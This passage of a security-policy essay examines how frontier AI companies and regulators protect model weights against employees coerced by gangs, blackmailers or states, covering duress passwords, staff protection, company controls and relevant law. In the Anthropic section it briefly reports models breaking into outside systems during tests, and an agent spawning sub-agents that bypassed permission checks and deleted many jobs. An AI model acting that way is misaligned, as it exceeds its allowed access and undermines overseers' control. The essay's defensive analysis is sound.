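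The programme also has a rule for victims of sexual assault who want to keep their report confidential. If the assault affects their work, a medical official can recommend that the certifying official suspend them, without revealing why. An AI company could give a confidential adviser the same power. The security team would still need to know which systems might be affected, but the employee's manager wouldn't need to hear about an affair or a debt.

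Suspending an employee's access can put them in danger if the coercer guesses why. A company could make the reason harder to guess by regularly suspending access for routine reasons, such as holidays, training and changes of project. An employee who has reported a threat could then tell the coercer that the suspension is routine and temporary.

Leniency also needs limits, or a willing thief who is about to be caught will claim to have been coerced. One reasonable test is whether the person came forward before anyone confronted them with the facts. The clearance guidelines apply this test to false statements. A company can promise not to dismiss someone who reports a threat before doing any damage, but it can't promise that prosecutors will be lenient with someone who has already handed over a model.

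### Duress signals

An employee who can't speak freely may still be able to raise an alarm by logging in with a panic password, which looks like an ordinary password but secretly alerts the system that someone is forcing the user to type it. Some burglar alarms already work this way. For example, the owner might enter the usual four-digit code with the last two digits swapped, which switches off the alarm but also alerts the security company.

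*Panic Passwords*, a 2008 paper by Clark and Hengartner, assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and watches the victim type. Even so, a burglar who only wants to avoid a silent alarm can't tell whether the victim entered the normal code or the panic code. Forcing the victim to enter both doesn't help him, because one of them will raise the alarm.

The scheme fails if the attacker needs only one genuine login, because he can make the victim log in twice with different passwords, and one of them must be the real one. A coercer who wants model weights needs only one login, provided he can finish copying them before help arrives.

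Clark and Hengartner suggest locking the account whenever someone uses two different valid passwords within a short time. The lock has to last longer than the attacker can wait, and it has to work the same way whichever password came first, so that the attacker learns nothing from it. An attacker who makes the victim write down both the real password and the panic password, then picks one at random, still gets the real one half the time. With four panic passwords, his chance would fall to one in five, but the victim would have to remember all five while terrified.

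A government that holds someone for months can wait out any lock. For patient attackers, the paper proposes a password of five dictionary words, where any other five dictionary words act as a panic password. The victim could keep inventing new panic passwords, and most typing mistakes would produce an invalid password rather than a false alarm. However, the system would have to respond convincingly to each panic password. A company could send a thief fake model weights, but the thief would discover they were fake by running them.

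The company can hide its response to a panic login more easily if it already delays every transfer. The request would wait for approval as usual while the company contacted the police, and the coercer would see nothing odd. Staff should reset panic passwords only in person, as with other logins. Clark and Hengartner also recommend this for serious uses.

False alarms could ruin a panic password system. If 500 employees each log in 250 times a year and accidentally enter the panic password once in every 10,000 logins, the company will get about 12 false alarms a year and perhaps never a real one. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar problem for guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and hammered on the wall of a uranium store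 before anyone came to check.

Clark and Hengartner found almost no published research on panic passwords, and they report no user tests or real cases. We therefore don't know how often frightened people remember the password, dare to use it or get help in time. A company that adopts one should rehearse the whole response, including what the police will do if there are hostages. It should also tell staff that they are free not to use it.

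### Protecting employees and their families

Much of the staff protection that RAND leaves until SL5 is cheap enough to start earlier. A company can bar most staff from seeing colleagues' home addresses, family details and the list of people who can approve a copy of the weights. It can also pay to have addresses removed from public databases, and give staff and their families a number to call at any hour.

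Families also need to know what to expect. The gangs in Belfast and Tonbridge both posed as police officers and used false reports of an accident. A family that knows this can phone the police on a number they already have before opening the door or getting into a car. The call costs nothing and might have delayed both gangs, though a gang at the door could still force its way in.

Bodyguards are only a partial solution because they add risks of their own. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. A bodyguard learns a family's routine, and a coercer can bribe or threaten the bodyguard too. Guards make sense for someone facing a specific threat, preferably for a limited time and with someone checking on the guards.

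An employer can do much less for an employee's relatives in a hostile country. It may be able to pay for a lawyer, help with a visa or ask its own government to raise the case, but each could make things worse if the relatives don't want attention. The employee should decide whether the employer takes any of these steps, with advice from someone who isn't responsible for protecting the model weights.

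### Support afterwards

A hostage is still at risk after coming home, because a coercer who has succeeded once may come back. The Tonbridge robbers told their victims that they knew where they lived. The employee may need somewhere else to stay, medical care and a lawyer who doesn't also represent the company. Investigators will want a detailed account quickly, in case something is still being copied, but someone else should look after the employee.

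Victims may also avoid counselling if they think they will lose their access as a result. Under the US clearance guidelines, officials can't judge someone unfavourably solely for getting counselling, and a company could make the same promise.

Treating victims of coercion badly could create a new insider threat. In the study of IT sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 percent of the attacks followed an unwelcome event at work, such as a demotion, a transfer or a dispute. Most people who lose a promotion don't sabotage anything, so the figure is little help in predicting what any one employee will do. But an employee who obeyed a gang to save a child and then lost their career for it would have an unusually strong grievance.

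Whether the employee should get their access back depends on whether the threat has ended. Arrests may have ended a gang's threat, and a blackmailer has little use for a secret that everyone knows. But a government that still has the employee's parents within reach can repeat its threat at any time. In that case, the employee could move to equally good work that doesn't involve the model weights, and the company should agree with them on what to tell colleagues about the move.

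## What frontier AI companies and regulators have put in place

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In its public report on these safeguards, Anthropic lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the physical attacks it considered. But ASL-3 isn't designed to stop most of the employees a coercer would choose.

### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

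ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not from "sophisticated" insiders. Insiders count as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This includes an engineer with that access who had never thought of stealing anything until a gang took their family hostage.

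The exclusion therefore covers nearly everyone who could copy the weights. ASL-3 should still cover threats against a receptionist or support technician who has no way to reach the weights. It is less clear whether the standard applies when a criminal gang threatens an engineer, because it covers attacks by gangs but excludes engineers.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its list of changes, where Anthropic describes the revision as minor. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

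Anthropic's explanation has also changed. The 2025 standard left out states that specifically target the company, including by compromising its staff, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that defending against such states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. The new reason is franker and more worrying, because it applies however dangerous the model is.

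The exclusion was still there six months later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic has controls that would hinder a coerced engineer. Anyone who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems and stops staff from writing weights to storage outside them.

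Anthropic described further changes after its models broke into outside systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems containing weights. It doesn't give the number of people who still have standing access, so we can't compare it with RAND's limit of 20. Attackers could also still gain by threatening people who can request temporary access.

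Several of the ten controls on Anthropic's February list, including security keys, approved devices and a rule that administrators log in again every hour, mainly stop a thief who has stolen a login. A coerced employee has the key and the device, and can log in again whenever the coercer demands it. Anthropic also rejects sensitive requests from unapproved network locations. That could force a kidnapper to let the employee travel to the office, but only if the company doesn't approve connections from home.

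A coerced employee might also use an AI agent to steal or sabotage models. In one incident from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, but copying files would have left no such obvious sign. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of AI on sensitive clusters.

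Anthropic plans to close some of these gaps. According to the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Such a system might flag an engineer's first request for a full copy of the weights, but it would be less likely to flag a coerced request from an engineer who makes one every week.

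A broader programme of security improvements, which now includes physical security at data centres, is due by July 2027. That may be too late, because Anthropic's roadmap says its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. For models that capable, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. It also recommends that developers restrict even malicious insiders with the most access, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the most useful sentence on coercion in any of the company's documents, because restrictions that stop a malicious chief executive should also stop one who is being coerced.

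But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument about pausing development, but a less persuasive reason to delay a rule barring the chief executive from copying the weights alone, which should barely slow a company down.

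### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels and adds one called Level 2+. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, and Level 2+ is meant to address both them and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind recommends it for models that could severely increase the harm from weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. The measures may include insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and checks of training data for tampering.

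Google DeepMind says it stops at Level 2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from a model's help have limited resources, and so are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as a crime syndicate. This fits RAND's scores, in which extortion seldom works for attackers less capable than a syndicate. But Google DeepMind's reasoning doesn't account for a syndicate that steals the weights and sells them to people who couldn't have stolen them.

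For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It expects defenders to adapt if the model leaks.

Level 3 is the first level at which the framework mentions measures to stop one person from getting access alone. Google DeepMind recommends that level for models that have already substantially sped up AI progress, and Level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Putting these access measures after background checks is the wrong order for a company worried about coercion, because a second approver might stop someone from acting to save their family and a background check can't.

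The levels are also recommendations, so Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if, for example, it matches what other companies use for similar models. But the company also says its security may commonly exceed the recommended level. Google may well require two approvers already, though the framework doesn't specify this. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes Level 2+ but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

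### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI gave its most specific public account of how it protects model weights in 2024. It said that staff needed approval from several people to access storage containing the weights, that this access expired, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. It had also hired an outside firm to try to break in.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. Staff could discuss some projects only with colleagues cleared for them, and had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain rooms. Limiting who can discuss a project limits what a threatened researcher can reveal. The fingerprint scans do little against coercion, because a coerced employee can still pass them.

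In December 2025 OpenAI listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and insider-risk programmes among its defences. It didn't say whether those programmes plan for employees acting under threat.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because the leaders can overrule the group, coercers have reason to threaten them too, although the committee might question a sudden rejection of a safeguard.

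### What the three companies claim

The table covers only what the companies have published. "Unknown" means these documents don't settle the point, and a company may do more than it says.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to withstand coerced staff who can reach the weights | No, it excludes them | Unknown; Level 2+ addresses insiders in general | Unknown |
| Requires several approvers for access to weights | Yes | Unknown; Level 3 may include this | Yes, as of 2024 |
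| Limits data leaving its systems | Yes | Unknown; Level 3 may include this | Yes |
| Protects staff away from work | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has outsiders test its security | Yes | Unknown; it mentions penetration tests but not who does them | Yes, as of 2024 |

Security tests by outside experts don't necessarily include coercion. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate insider threats and to test the physical security of its offices. It hasn't published results showing what happens when an authorised employee cooperates with the attackers, which is the most important test for coercion.

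Other developers have safety policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them, including Meta's and xAI's but none from a Chinese company. Readers can infer little about who can copy a developer's model weights from the fact that it has a policy.

### Which parts of a coercive attack these measures address

A coercer needs someone with enough access, leverage over that person, an action the person can complete, and enough time. The companies' published measures mostly address three of these:

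| What the coercer needs | Published measures that make it harder |
|---|---|
| Access | Fewer people with standing access, divided projects |
| Leverage | Background checks, sweeps for listening devices |
| An action the person can complete | Second approvers, blocked connections, storage restrictions |
| Time | Limits on data speed, expiring access, monitoring |

The measures to stop someone from gaining leverage over key personnel are the weakest. A background check may uncover a debt that a blackmailer could exploit, and a search for hidden microphones may find one before it records a secret, but neither helps when a gang takes a hostage.

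Companies may have measures against coercion that they haven't made public. Only staff need to know about a promise not to punish employees who report threats, and a duress signal works better if criminals don't know about it. In 2024 Anthropic planned an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. It hasn't said whether the programme also protects people who report threats against themselves.

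Concentrating on access, action and time is a reasonable way to protect the weights, but it does less to protect the employee.

The measures against sabotage are weaker than those against theft. Anthropic requires extra reviews and digital signatures for some code changes, and Google DeepMind may check training data for tampering. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The prototype could reveal that someone had swapped the model, but not that a coerced employee had poisoned the approved model during training.

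### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders.

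The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice recommends training on insider threats, ways to report them, independent security reviews, and background checks for people who could access unreleased model weights. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same aims. The EU AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break its rules for general-purpose AI models.

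Anthropic signed the Code, and the company's standard covers some insiders. The Commission would have to decide whether a company can satisfy the Code if its standard excludes everyone who can reach the weights. That decision would matter more to a coerced engineer than most of the Code's detailed recommendations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or changes by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing modest controls and keeping to them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

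In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both the California law and the EU Code. According to the document, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still applies and sometimes goes beyond the law. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an outsider has to read both to learn what OpenAI has promised.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifically requires a company to plan for threats against employees' families. Bills pending in the US Congress create no duties until they pass.

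### The SL5 standard and help from governments

Nobody can yet buy or certify security at SL5, RAND's top level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls the benchmarks preliminary. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could build to. There is good reason to start early, because a company can change an approval rule in a week but may have to redesign a data centre to isolate the machines inside it.

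In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It mostly measured how much the isolation slowed people down, and put off adding equally strong physical security. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much SL5 would slow researchers than of whether a coerced employee could carry a disk out of the room.

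In 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to bring AI companies and intelligence agencies closer together. The US government's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to counter security risks, including insider threats.

That is an intention, but a threatened engineer needs a specific person to call. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is interested in particular employees long before their company does, and police can protect a family in ways that an employer can't. No company has said publicly whether it has a standing arrangement to receive such warnings or to get police protection for employees' families. Closer ties also have a drawback, because an employee whose parents live under a hostile government may be less willing to report a threat if the report goes straight to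 an intelligence agency.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Anthropic says it redacts its safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. If approvals lapsed during outages, for example, a coercer who knew this could wait for one. Anthropic's policy also allows it to withhold material for other good reasons, namely to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or respect people's privacy.

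The missing details often determine whether a control works. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic attached a redacted note to its description of the second-approver rule, probably its most important control against coercion. In August it redacted caveats on six of its ten controls for protecting weights, without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the second-approver rule would hinder a kidnapper.

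In a letter about the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered several questions, including which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Secrecy is also weaker protection against coercion than against hacking. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and the unredacted roadmap with all full-time staff. This helps accountability because employees can object if the public version is misleading. But it also lets a coercer learn the caveats by threatening any one of hundreds of people, most of whom can't access the weights and may not think of themselves as targets. The company could reduce this risk by sharing the weaknesses of the second-approver rule with fewer people than the rest of the report.

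Outside reviewers are a possible compromise, since they can read the secret version and publish a judgement. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits so much that the public can't assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of any report, but that review may be private. Reviewers must be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, though the company may divide the work among several specialists. At least one reviewer should come from banking or nuclear security, because someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities may not know how kidnappers get past a two-person rule.

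SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version preserves evidence for an investigation, but it doesn't help anyone judge the controls before a theft.

Some facts about these controls would be safe to publish and might deter a coercer. For example, a reviewer could confirm that no single employee, including the chief executive, can copy the weights or switch off the rule that prevents it. The reviewer wouldn't need to reveal how the rule works or who the approvers are.
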